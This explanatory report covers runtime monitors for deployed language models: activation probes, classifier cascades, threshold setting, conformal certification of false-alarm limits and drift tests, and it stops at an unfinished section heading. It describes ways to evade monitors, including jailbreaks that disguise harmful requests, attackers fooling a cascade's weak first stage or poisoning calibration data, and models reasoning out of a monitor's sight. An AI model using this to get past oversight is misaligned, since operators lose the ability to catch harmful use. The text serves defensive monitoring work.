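# Runtime monitoring and assurance evidence for deployed language models

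## From a research probe to a deployed monitor

A runtime monitor watches a language model while people use it and can raise an alarm. Depending on the design, it reads users' requests, the model's answers, the reasoning the model writes before answering, the actions it takes through software tools, or the numbers inside the model. AI companies run monitors because determined users keep finding "jailbreaks", phrasings that get past a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Google uses monitors against cyber misuse of its Gemini models, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

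Assurance evidence lets others judge whether a deployed monitor does the job its operator relies on it to do. Much of the research behind these systems shows only that a small classifier can distinguish harmful text from harmless text in a prepared data set.

### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, pieces about as long as a short word, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for each token, called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations as the numbers in the middle, between the words that go in and the words that come out. People can't tell what these numbers mean by looking at them, but many properties of a text correspond to a direction in the numbers, so a suitably weighted sum is high when the property is present and low when it is absent. An activation probe is a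 small classifier that computes a score from activations, and a linear probe uses such a weighted sum to do it.

In the simplest version that Kramár and colleagues tested, the probe averages over all the tokens in a request:

$$s = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_j + b\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens, **x**ⱼ is the list of activations for token *j* at one chosen layer, **w** is an equally long list of weights, and *b* is a constant. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps the result to a score between 0 and 1. Researchers fit **w** and *b* on labelled examples so that the scores match the labels as closely as possible, without changing the language model.

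Suppose a toy model has only two activations per token, a probe has **w** = (2, −1) and *b* = −1, and a request has three tokens with activations (1, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 3). The weighted sums are 2, 5 and 1. Their mean is 2.67, adding *b* gives 1.67, and σ turns that into a score of 0.84. If the same three tokens appear in a request with 97 others whose weighted sums are all −1, the mean drops to −0.89 and the score to 0.13. Averaging can therefore hide a short harmful passage in a long harmless text, so Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, also tried a running average that gives half its weight to the newest token. They used the highest value this average reached anywhere in the prompt as the score.

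*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly typical experiment. The researchers trained a probe to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the training examples. The probe used activations from layer 31 of Meta's 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B, and the researchers tested it on medical notes, tool-use dialogues and other material unlike the training text. It performed about as well as medium-sized language models doing the same job, with roughly a millionth of the computation.

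### What a monitor can read, and at what price

A probe needs little extra computation because it reuses activations the model computes anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) estimates that a probe reading 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate language model with four billion parameters, small by current standards, needs about eight billion. The probe's score is also available while the model is still writing. However, a probe requires access to the model's internals and works only on the model whose activations it learned from.

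Activations are also limited in what they can add to the text, as Gao (2026) explains in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. A model computes its activations from the text it is given, so in principle the full text already contains any information the activations carry about what will happen next. In practice, the available text classifier may be much too weak to extract it. A probe's advantage over a text classifier is therefore that it needs less compute or is easier to train, and does not show that the probe has privileged access to a hidden intention.

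Monitors that read text are usually language models themselves. They work even when the operator can't access the monitored model's internals, but they cost more than probes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's early text classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the guarded model, and Kramár and colleagues point out that a monitor as capable as the model it monitors could double that cost. A text monitor can also miss an attack if it reads only the model's answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that attackers could have a model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", which looks innocent without the request, so they switched to a classifier that reads the request and answer together.

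Many current models also write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the answer or action. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 24 test environments to measure whether a monitor could predict behavior such as cheating on a task. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than those that read only actions and final answers. These monitors are again language models, and larger ones that reason for longer generally do better, so good monitoring costs more to run.

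That result is a year old, and it holds less well for newer models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Lindsey also cites an OpenAI finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less informative to a monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and concludes that monitoring internal activity has become more urgent.

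A monitor can also check tool actions. An agent, meaning a model that acts through software, leaves a trail of commands, file edits and web requests, which is the signal closest to actual damage. Fixed rules, such as no deletions outside the project folder, can check part of this trail with almost no compute, while a language model that reviews all of it needs as much compute as any other text monitor. It is hard to infer purpose from an action alone, since the same command copies a database for a backup or for a theft. Timing also matters more here, because a monitor that doesn't hold an action back until it has a score can only report the damage afterwards.

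### One exchange through a cascade

Developers build monitors in stages to limit how much compute they use. In a cascade, a monitor that needs little compute screens everything and passes suspicious or uncertain cases to one that needs more. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built a cascade for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

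Suppose a user asks Claude how to produce a toxic gas. While Claude processes the request and writes its answer, a linear probe computes a running score from Claude's activations, smoothed so that one odd token cannot trigger the next check. If the score stays below a first threshold, the conversation continues uninterrupted. If it goes above, the system sends the request and the answer so far to a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The system then combines the two results, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier. If the combined score exceeds a second threshold, the system withholds the rest of the answer and the user gets a refusal.

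Anthropic tried the system out from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, in which a monitor runs on live traffic and records its decisions without acting on them. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. Out of 10,000 exchanges, that makes about 550 for the second stage and five alarms. The extra computation came to 3.5% of what Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers needed. (That figure compares two safeguards. It is not a share of Claude's own running cost.)

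If the first stage uses C₁ compute per case, the second uses C₂, and a fraction *f* of cases goes on to the second, the average compute per case is C₁ + *f*·C₂. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use illustrative figures of 0.1% of the guarded model's compute for a probe and 25% for a large text classifier. If 5.5% of cases go on to the classifier, the pair uses about 1.5% on average, compared with 25% for running the classifier on every case.

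Designers differ on which cases to pass on. Anthropic's probe forwards whatever looks suspicious. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds, treat cases below the lower one as harmless and those above the upper one as harmful, and send only the cases in between to a language model. Sending on about 8% of cases this way produced fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars are wide. The weaker monitor can improve the stronger one, probably because they make different errors. *Activation Monitoring*, an early comparison, reports that the errors of probes were uncorrelated with those of text classifiers.

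The first stage is the obvious weak point. A harmful request that the lightweight probe clears never reaches the better monitor, so an attacker only has to fool the probe reliably.

### Ten scored cases

A score raises no alarm until someone picks a threshold. Suppose a probe for cyber misuse gives ten requests these scores:

| Request | Truth | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Student asks how a famous data breach worked | harmless | 0.94 |
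| Working ransomware | harmful | 0.91 |
| Break-in to a named company's server | harmful | 0.86 |
| Fake bank login page to steal passwords | harmful | 0.80 |
| Attack code, disguised as part of a story | harmful | 0.62 |
| Developer wants own code checked for holes | harmless | 0.62 |
| Resetting a lost password | harmless | 0.41 |
| Fixing a network script | harmless | 0.30 |
| Summary of a news story | harmless | 0.15 |
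| Soup recipe | harmless | 0.08 |

With the threshold at 0.70, three of the four harmful requests and one of the six harmless ones raise an alarm. The detection rate, the share of harmful requests that raise an alarm, is 75%, so the miss rate is 25%. The false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that raise an alarm, is 17%. At a threshold of 0.50, the monitor detects all four harmful requests, but the false positive rate doubles to 33%. To avoid a false alarm on the student's request, an operator has to raise the threshold to 0.94, where the monitor detects none of the harmful requests.

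Research papers often summarise a probe with a number that involves no threshold. AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, with ties counted as half. With S⁺ for the score of a harmful case and S⁻ for that of a harmless one, Gao writes it as

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-)$$

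The table contains 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of a harmful and a harmless request. The three highest-scoring harmful requests each outscore five of the six harmless ones. The disguised request outscores four and ties with one. Counting the tie as half, the total is 19.5 out of 24, an AUROC of 0.81.

A monitor can have a decent AUROC and still be useless to an operator who tolerates no false alarms. A monitor with a worse AUROC might suit that operator better. For example, if two of four harmful requests outscored all six harmless ones and the other two each outscored only two harmless ones, the AUROC would be 16/24, or 0.67, but the operator could detect half the harmful requests with no false alarms.

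The same gap appears at realistic scale. McKenzie and colleagues' preferred probe design had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. On the test data, at a false positive rate of 1%, their best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best language model detected 55%. The researchers concluded that neither probes nor most of the language models could be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. Even a 1% false positive rate would produce 10,000 false alarms per million harmless requests.

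Gao distinguishes a probe's ranking ability from its value in an alarm policy. An alarm policy consists of a score, a threshold, the unit by which the operator counts alarms, and the action an alarm triggers.

### What an offline result leaves open

An operator who wants others to rely on a monitor has to justify that reliance, and safety-critical industries do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. For example, the claim might be that a chat service will not give a novice usable instructions for making a nerve agent, and the evidence might be a record of hired testers who tried to get such instructions and failed. The argument connecting the two would have to explain, among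 other things, why those testers are a fair stand-in for real attackers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds that the claim must concern an outcome, so following a good procedure is not enough, and that the case must specify the conditions under which it holds. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases mostly justify a release once the system is built, whereas engineers in other industries maintain the case from first design to decommissioning.

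A probe result on stored, labelled text can serve as evidence in such a case, but only once the claim is definite. Gao lists eight things that a claim about a monitor has to fix, among them what the monitor is supposed to predict, when it takes its reading, and which simpler monitor it has to beat. Attackers, coverage and the people who handle alarms do not have entries of their own on that list, and a deployed monitor depends on them just as much. The main open questions are these:

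- Which threshold? A researcher can report detection at any false positive rate after the fact. An operator has to fix the threshold in advance, using a calibration set (labelled cases kept aside for the purpose).
- On what unit? An agent may call the model many times in one task. If each harmless call has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless task of ten calls has a 40% chance of at least one, and a task of twenty calls has a 64% chance.
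- Under what shift? Users send longer texts than the training examples, or write in other languages, and the developer may update the very model whose activations the probe reads.
- Against which attacker? The human attacks on which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested their probes came from people who were attacking other models and knew nothing about the probes.
- With what coverage? A monitor is no help on traffic that bypasses it. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from a research institute on AI governance, recommends that companies report the fraction of model outputs they monitor, separately for each type of deployment.
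- Who responds? GovAI notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attack transcripts, but not how often those transcripts get as far as a human reviewer. Later filters can discard a transcript that the monitor flagged correctly.

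## Setting the alarm threshold

An operator has to choose a threshold before knowing which live cases are harmful. Google DeepMind weighted each kind of error and chose the threshold with the lowest weighted total. Anthropic fixed the share of ordinary chats that a classifier may refuse. Operators can also use a statistical method to certify that the false positive rate stays below a chosen limit, as long as the calibration cases resemble the live ones.

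### Weighing false alarms against misses

Kramár and colleagues chose the thresholds of their Gemini probes on validation data, meaning labelled examples that they kept out of training. With one data set of each kind, the quantity they minimised is

$$\text{loss}(\tau)=\frac{50\,F_{\text{ordinary}}(\tau)+2\,F_{\text{lookalike}}(\tau)+5\,M(\tau)}{50+2+5}$$

Here τ is the threshold and *M* is the miss rate. The two *F* terms are the false positive rates on ordinary requests and on "hard negatives", which are harmless cybersecurity questions that look like attacks. The researchers reasoned that real attacks are very rare, so a monitor should almost never flag an ordinary request but can occasionally flag a harmless security question.

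The ten scored requests from the previous section show how the weights work. The student's question about a data breach and the developer's request for a code check are lookalikes, and the other four harmless requests are ordinary. At a threshold of 0.70, the monitor flags one of the two lookalikes and misses one of the four attacks, so the loss is (2 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.25)/57, or 0.039. At 0.50, it flags both lookalikes and misses no attacks, for a loss of 0.035. Below 0.41, it also flags the password reset, an ordinary request, which adds 0.22 to the loss. The best threshold is therefore around 0.50.

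If misses had a weight of 1 instead of 5, the best threshold in this example would be 0.94, where the monitor detects no attacks at all. Kramár and colleagues started out with a weight of 1 and changed it after seeing very high miss rates. For the probe they selected, the original weights gave a false positive rate of 0.21% on short ordinary requests and a miss rate of 16.71% on short attacks. With the final weights, the figures were 0.7% and 8.58%. (The lookalikes had no validation set, so their weight affected only the comparison of finished probes on test data.)

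These weights apply to rates, so they depend on an unstated assumption about how common attacks are. If a fraction π of requests are attacks, a ratio of 5 to 50 is appropriate when one missed attack does as much damage as about 0.1/π false alarms. That is 100 false alarms if one request in a thousand is an attack, and 100,000 if one in a million is. An operator who reuses the weights on a service where attacks are more or less common is therefore making a different judgement about the harm of a missed attack relative to a false alarm.

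### Fixing the refusal rate on ordinary chats

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set the thresholds of several classifiers so that each one refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats with ChatGPT. This method needs no harmful examples or labels, because requests for help with weapons are so rare in such a collection that an operator can treat practically every refusal as a false alarm. It also makes classifiers easy to compare, because researchers can count how many attacks get past each one at the same false-alarm rate.

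The rate on a public collection is only a rough guide to the rate in service. Two of Anthropic's systems set to a 0.1% target refused 0.073% and 0.038% of the company's own traffic. Both rates were below the target, but one was almost twice the other.

The rule also makes less sense for the first stage of a cascade, where a false alarm only triggers some extra computation. In an earlier cascade of two text classifiers, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues instead used attacks to set the first-stage threshold, making it low enough to send the vast majority of their own red-teaming examples to the second classifier.

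Any rate measured on a sample also has a sampling error. Ten refusals in 10,000 chats is a rate of 0.1%, but a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18% could plausibly produce that count. Sampling error hardly matters with millions of chats but matters a great deal with a few hundred labelled agent tasks, where certified limits are most useful.

### Certifying a limit on false alarms

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, describe two ways to certify a threshold for a monitor that scores a model's output as it appears. The output comes in steps, which can be tokens, stages of a solution or turns in a conversation. The monitor raises an alarm at the first step whose score crosses the threshold. (Their scores measure safety, so their monitor alarms when a score is too low. The explanation here turns the scale round, so that high scores are suspicious.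 The mathematics is the same.)

Checking at every step multiplies the opportunities for a false alarm. The previous section's 40% for ten independent checks at 5% each is 1 − 0.95¹⁰. In general, for a false positive rate *p* per check and *m* independent checks,

$$\Pr(\text{at least one false alarm}) = 1-(1-p)^m$$

If an output is checked ten times and the checks are independent, each check needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% to keep the rate for the whole output at 5%. But successive scores of the same output are rarely independent. Gao points out that without independence, ten checks at 5% each could give an overall rate anywhere from 5% to 50%.

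Schirmer and colleagues avoid this problem by treating each output as one case. An output raises an alarm exactly when its highest score is above the threshold, so the operator needs only that score, however the steps depend on one another.

Their first procedure is conformal risk control, which comes from *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). To limit the false positive rate to ε, the operator takes these steps:

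1. Collect *n* harmless outputs that resemble those in deployment and that played no part in training the monitor.
2. Record the highest score of each output.
3. For each possible threshold λ, count the outputs whose highest score is above it. Call this number *k*(λ).
4. Take the lowest threshold for which

$$\frac{k(\lambda)+1}{n+1}\le\varepsilon$$

With 99 harmless outputs and a limit of 5%, up to four may exceed the threshold, since (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) is 5%. The threshold is therefore the fifth-highest score.

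This works because a new harmless output from the same source as the 99 is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It raises an alarm only if it lands in the top five, which has a 5% chance. The technical condition is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely.

The extra 1 in the formula counts the new output as if it were certain to raise an alarm. *CORA* (2026), which applies the same correction to agents that operate mobile apps, explains that the loss on the unseen case can be at most 1, so adding 1 covers the worst outcome. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves the result for any loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter, so an operator could also limit the average severity of errors.

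The 5% false positive rate is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new outputs. An operator has only one calibration set, and an unlucky one leaves the threshold too low until the next calibration. With 99 independent cases, about 44% of calibration sets give a threshold with an actual false positive rate above 5%.

The second procedure limits how often this happens. It builds on *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) and requires the operator to choose a second number, δ, the acceptable chance of a bad calibration set. For each possible threshold, the operator computes an upper confidence bound, a figure that is at least as high as the true false positive rate in at least 1 − δ of calibration sets. The operator then takes the lowest threshold whose bound is no higher than ε. If *R* is the true false positive rate at the chosen threshold, the two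 guarantees are

$$\mathbb{E}[R]\le\varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr(R\le\varepsilon)\ge 1-\delta$$

The upper bound can be calculated in several ways. Schirmer and colleagues use the Hoeffding–Bentkus formula, but *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* recommends the exact binomial calculation when each case either raises an alarm or doesn't. This calculation gives the probability that a threshold with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would produce so few alarms by chance. With 99 harmless outputs, that probability is 12% for two or fewer alarms and 4% for one or none. At 95% confidence, therefore, at most one output may exceed the threshold, compared with four under conformal risk control.

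The average false positive rate at this stricter threshold is 2%, well under the 5% the operator was willing to accept, and the monitor detects fewer harmful outputs. More data narrows the gap. With 1,000 harmless outputs, the high-confidence rule allows 38 to exceed the threshold, and conformal risk control allows 49.

Gao notes that the high-confidence guarantee also needs a stronger assumption than exchangeability, namely that the calibration cases are independent of one another. Ten retries of the same task, for example, don't count as ten independent cases.

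### How many harmless cases it takes

There is a minimum number of cases below which no threshold can be certified at all. The strictest threshold that calibration data can support is the highest harmless score in the set. Suppose that threshold is still too low, so that more than a fraction α of all harmless cases score above it. For this to happen, every one of the *n* calibration cases must have missed the top α of scores, and the probability of that is (1 − α)ⁿ. The operator needs this probability to be at most δ:

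$$(1-\alpha)^n\le\delta \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

The operator needs 59 independent harmless cases for a 5% rate at 95% confidence, because log(0.05)/log(0.95) is 58.4. Conformal risk control needs fewer, because 1/(*n* + 1) only has to be at most the limit.

| Limit on the false positive rate | Cases for an average guarantee | Cases for 95% confidence |
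|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 |

At 95% confidence, the number of independent harmless cases needed to certify a limit on the false-alarm rate is roughly three divided by that limit, so a 0.01% limit requires about 30,000 cases. A company with millions of chats can easily collect that many. For an agent that works for hours on each task, running 30,000 independent tasks would be a huge undertaking. Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases in one benchmark, too few to certify even a 10% limit.

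*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) builds the same minimum number of calibration cases into a method for predicting when an agent will fail. With fewer cases, its algorithm sets the threshold to infinity, so the monitor never raises an alarm. Such a monitor satisfies any limit on false alarms, so a certificate that the limit is met is of little use without a detection rate.

A threshold set with exactly the minimum number of calibration cases is also unreliable. It sits at the highest harmless score, so one odd harmless case can push it above nearly all the harmful ones. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) measured how calibration set size affects an email classifier with a 1% limit on false positives. With 100 legitimate emails, the false positive rate averaged 0.6% with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, so some calibration sets gave a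 rate above the limit. With 1,000 emails, the standard deviation fell to 0.2 points. They recommend collecting at least 1,000 cases and having people review everything until then.

### How certified thresholds perform

Schirmer and colleagues first tested their two procedures on mathematics problems, where an "unsafe" output is a wrong solution. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B-Instruct solved 26%. A third model, trained to judge steps of mathematical reasoning, scored each step as it appeared. OpenAI's o3-mini labeled each solution by comparing its final answer with the correct one.

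They compared their thresholds with two versions of E-valuator. At each step, E-valuator estimates how much more typical the scores so far are of failed attempts than of successful ones, and it raises an alarm when this ratio, rather than the raw score, gets high enough. One version uses a limit fixed in advance by theory, and the other sets its limit from calibration cases.

Both simple procedures kept false alarms within their limits. The E-valuator with the fixed limit exceeded its 5% and 10% targets on Mistral's solutions, probably because the theory assumes the exact ratio is known, but the method has to estimate it. The E-valuators tended to detect more wrong solutions, but much later than the simple thresholds, which raised their alarms about halfway through a solution. This delay matters if the monitor is meant to stop a harmful answer before the user has read it. As expected, conformal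 risk control detected more wrong solutions than the high-confidence procedure.

The researchers then turned to harmful content, with two data sets:

- **FineHarm** consists of single exchanges. The monitor was a small model whose developers had trained it on the same data set to recognise harm token by token. Both simple procedures detected nearly all the harmful outputs.
- **Anthropic's red-teaming data** consists of longer conversations in which people tried to get a model to misbehave. The monitor was Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier from Meta, which scored the conversation after each turn. Detection stayed below 80%.

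False alarms stayed within the limits on both data sets. The guarantee held for both the better and the worse monitor, so it does not show which one is useful. The red-teaming result may also overstate Llama Guard's performance, because those conversations date from 2022, before Llama Guard existed, and nobody in them was trying to fool it.

Running a second model at every step costs a lot, so Schirmer and colleagues also tried a signal that costs almost nothing. A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and an unusually low probability suggests that the model was unsure. For each reasoning step, they used the lowest token probability in place of the score from the external verifier. With the permitted false positive rate at about 30%, this detected around half of Mistral's wrong solutions, while the external verifier detected over 90%. Some other measures of the model's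 confidence did no better. (A 30% false positive rate is far above anything a chat service could accept, so even the better result is only a comparison of signals.)

Bista and colleagues asked whether certification improves on ordinary tuning. They had three language models score emails as legitimate or unwanted, with a 1% limit on false alarms. They compared thresholds tuned on validation data with thresholds from a conformal procedure that used 2,000 legitimate emails.

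| Scorer | False positives, tuned | Detection, tuned | False positives, certified | Detection, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (small, trained for the task) | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

Certification made little difference to BERT, which produced 1,176 different scores. Claude produced only 11, and GPT-4o only 10. With so few scores, many emails tie, and the operator can't place a threshold between them. To stay under 1%, the operator had to set GPT-4o's threshold at a level that let through almost half of the unwanted emails. Averaging three runs of GPT-4o at a nonzero temperature, which makes its answers vary, gave 105 different scores and raised certified detection to 73.2%.

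Claude's 4.0% false-positive rate is weaker evidence for certification than it looks, because chance is a poor explanation for it. The validation set had 1,705 legitimate emails. A threshold with a true rate of 4% would flag about 68 of them, and would almost never flag 17 or fewer, as the 1% target requires. The tuning procedure may have mishandled tied scores, in which case more careful tuning would have closed much of the gap. Bista and colleagues say that certification doesn't improve a scorer's ranking, and that someone who knew the test labels could pick the same threshold by hand.

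All these results limit false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues show that the same steps can limit the miss rate instead, by calibrating on harmful outputs and choosing the highest threshold that still satisfies the limit. This worked in their mathematics experiment, though a low miss rate came with many false alarms. They write that no existing tool for monitoring language models, including E-valuator, guarantees a limit on the miss rate. Sadhuka and colleagues mention, however, that a user could get this guarantee by swapping the two hypotheses in E-valuator's test.

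The greater difficulty is finding the harmful cases. This month's harmless traffic represents next month's fairly well, but nobody has a representative sample of the attacks that people will invent next month.

### What a low false positive rate means when harm is rare

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor has a false positive rate of 0.05% and detects 80% of harmful exchanges. It raises 8 true alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so only one alarm in 626 is real. If π is the share of exchanges that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

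$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

This result depends heavily on the assumption that there are 10 harmful exchanges. If there were 10,000, the monitor would raise 8,000 true alarms and the same 5,000 false ones.

In the original example, half the alarms would be real only if the false positive rate fell to eight in ten million. To certify that rate at 95% confidence, an operator would need about 3.7 million independent harmless cases, more than most safety teams could check by hand.

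Whether 5,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on what an alarm does. If each one stops a single answer, one user in 2,000 has to rephrase a question. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each one, the operator needs more than 400 hours to find 8 harmful exchanges. If each one closes an account, the policy is indefensible. Adding a second check that cleared 99% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the true ones would leave 50 false alarms and about 7 true ones.

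Operators can also set stricter limits for more drastic actions. Bista and colleagues allow at most 10% of legitimate emails to go to an analyst or further, at most 1% to go to a specialist or further, and at most 0.5% to be blocked automatically. The operator must be able to reverse an automatic block.

The weighted-error rule can go wrong if its user forgets the base rate, because a false positive rate of 0.7% looks small beside a miss rate of 8.58%. In a service with 10 million exchanges, 0.7% is 70,000 false alarms. Anthropic's rule and the certified limits both start from the false positive rate for ordinary users, which makes the workload easier to predict. The detection rate then depends on how well the monitor performs at that threshold.

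### When live traffic stops matching the calibration data

A certified limit is guaranteed only if the live harmless cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. Bista and colleagues give a bound for when they don't. If the two distributions differ by at most η in total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability they give to any event), the false positive rate is at most α + η, where α is the certified limit. This bound is reassuring for a 10% limit but almost useless for a very low one. With a limit of 0.1% and a difference of 1%, the bound is 1.1%, eleven times the limit.

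They also tested such a mismatch. With a limit of 1%, BERT's false positive rate was 2.1% when they set its threshold on legitimate emails from the company Enron and tested it on legitimate emails from SpamAssassin, a public collection for testing spam filters. GPT-4o's rate was 1.7% when they swapped the two sources. The rate stayed within the limit in three of the other cases they report.

The way an operator collects harmless cases can also cause mismatches, because cases that an earlier monitor cleared automatically, or that a customer confirmed as legitimate, are not a random sample of harmless traffic. Any change to the scorer, including a new prompt for a language model that acts as the monitor, invalidates the old calibration. Bista and colleagues advise freezing the scorer, scoring a fresh set of harmless cases with it, and only then deploying it.

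Attackers who disguise harmful requests lower the detection rate but don't change the false positive rate on harmless requests. To undermine the limit on false alarms, they would have to change the harmless traffic or get their own material into the calibration set. High-scoring attacks labeled harmless, for example, would raise the threshold.

Operators can look for some of these failures by tracking the monitor's scores over time. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as change-point detection, which uses tests designed to detect a switch from one distribution to another in a stream of numbers while keeping both false alarms and delay low. The change may come from new users, an updated model, different documents for the model to search or a new refusal policy.

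Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a simple version called a sliding-window Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. It compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a reference set of the same size:

$$D=\max_x\left|F_{\text{recent}}(x)-F_{\text{reference}}(x)\right|$$

*F*(*x*) is the share of scores at or below *x*. If 90% of the reference scores but only 60% of recent ones are at or below 0.2, *D* is at least 0.3. Leong ran the test on 50 streams that contained no change, recorded the highest *D* in each, and set the alarm level at the 97th percentile of those values.

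In 800 runs with four safety classifiers and five kinds of change, the test detected 86.8% of the changes while raising no alarm on a matching stream without a change. With a window of 100 scores, detection took about 40 inputs on average. But the changes were drastic, since each stream switched at one point from harmless prompts to a block of 300 altered ones, most of them harmful. False alarms also became 5.4 times as common on mixed traffic more like a real service's, unless Leong recalibrated the test on such traffic.

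A test that runs after every input also has the problem of repeated checks, and over months of traffic a false alarm becomes almost certain. Betting tests avoid this. The test starts with imaginary wealth of 1 and bets at each step that the next score *Z* will be above its usual average μ:

$$W_t=W_{t-1}\left(1+b_t(Z_t-\mu)\right)$$

The stake *b*ₜ must be fixed before the score arrives and be small enough that wealth can't become negative. As long as nothing has changed, the bets are fair and the expected wealth stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, however long the test runs. For α = 5%, the alarm level is 20. Suppose the usual average score is 0.1 and the stake is 2. A score of 0.6 doubles the wealth, so five such scores in a row take it from 1 to 32 and raise an alarm. A score of 0.05 reduces the wealth by a tenth.

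*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) uses this freedom to handle unpredictable changes in traffic. Without it, a team would have to choose between a test that is sensitive to one kind of change and one that is weakly sensitive to many. With betting, the team can start with broad bets and change them when it notices a pattern, as long as it places each bet before seeing the next case.

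The guarantee depends on knowing the true average, which operators estimate in practice. Leong also tried a related betting test with the same settings for all four classifiers. It raised false alarms in at most 1% of the streams without a change, compared with 2% to 9.5% for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, but it detected only 57% to 77% of the changes for the two largest classifiers.

The same kind of mathematics can also test whether a mathematical model fits the system it describes. Formal verification depends on this fit because it proves properties of the model, not of the system itself. In *Alignment Monitoring*, Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025) describe a monitor that measures the fit, which they call "alignment". The monitor uses the model to predict each next state, scores the prediction once the state is known, and keeps a running interval for the average score that holds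 at all times with high probability. It often needed only a few hundred observations to tell which of two models fitted better. They tested it on standard probabilistic models whose states are fully visible, a much easier setting than a language model in use.

Scores can change without the monitor getting worse, for example when users start asking about a new topic that it handles well. An operator therefore needs labels to measure errors, but labels are expensive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a small number of human labels with many from another language model. In a question-answering test, the researchers introduced questions that the deployed model couldn't answer, and combining the labels raised the alarm significantly sooner. More accurate labelling models gave tighter estimates of the error.

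After such an alarm, the safest response is to collect new harmless cases and set the threshold again. Leong tried to reuse the old calibration cases instead, giving more weight to those that most resembled the new traffic. For three of the four classifiers, the method failed without warning. The old and new cases were so easy to tell apart that every old case received the same minimum weight, which left the calibration unchanged.

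Drift tests are also unlikely to reveal a careful attacker. Ten harmful requests among ten million barely affect the distribution of scores, and requests get past the monitor because their scores look ordinary. The false positive rate can therefore stay at the level the operator certified while the detection rate falls to zero.

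## Checking actions against written rules

A program can detect some failures from the order of events in a log of an agent's actions, without using a score. For example, it can check whether the agent paid an invoice before asking for approval.

Engineers call this practice runtime verification. Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, define it as techniques for checking whether one run of a system satisfies or violates a stated property. Engineers can check the run online, while the system operates, or offline, from stored logs. The practice grew out of model checking, which goes through every possible execution of a model of the system. That is impossible for a language model with access to email and a bank account. Runtime verification needs no such model, because it examines only what the real system did. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*,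 argues that this suits language models, whose internal reasoning engineers can't verify. However, each verdict covers only one run. *Introduction to Runtime Verification* describes the results as very precise but the coverage of possible executions as limited.

A log can also show differences that don't appear in the final result. In an example from *AgentLTL* (2026), an agent answered the same question about some code twice. Both runs reached the same correct answer by different steps, so a test of the answer alone can't distinguish them.

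### A payment rule and a five-event log

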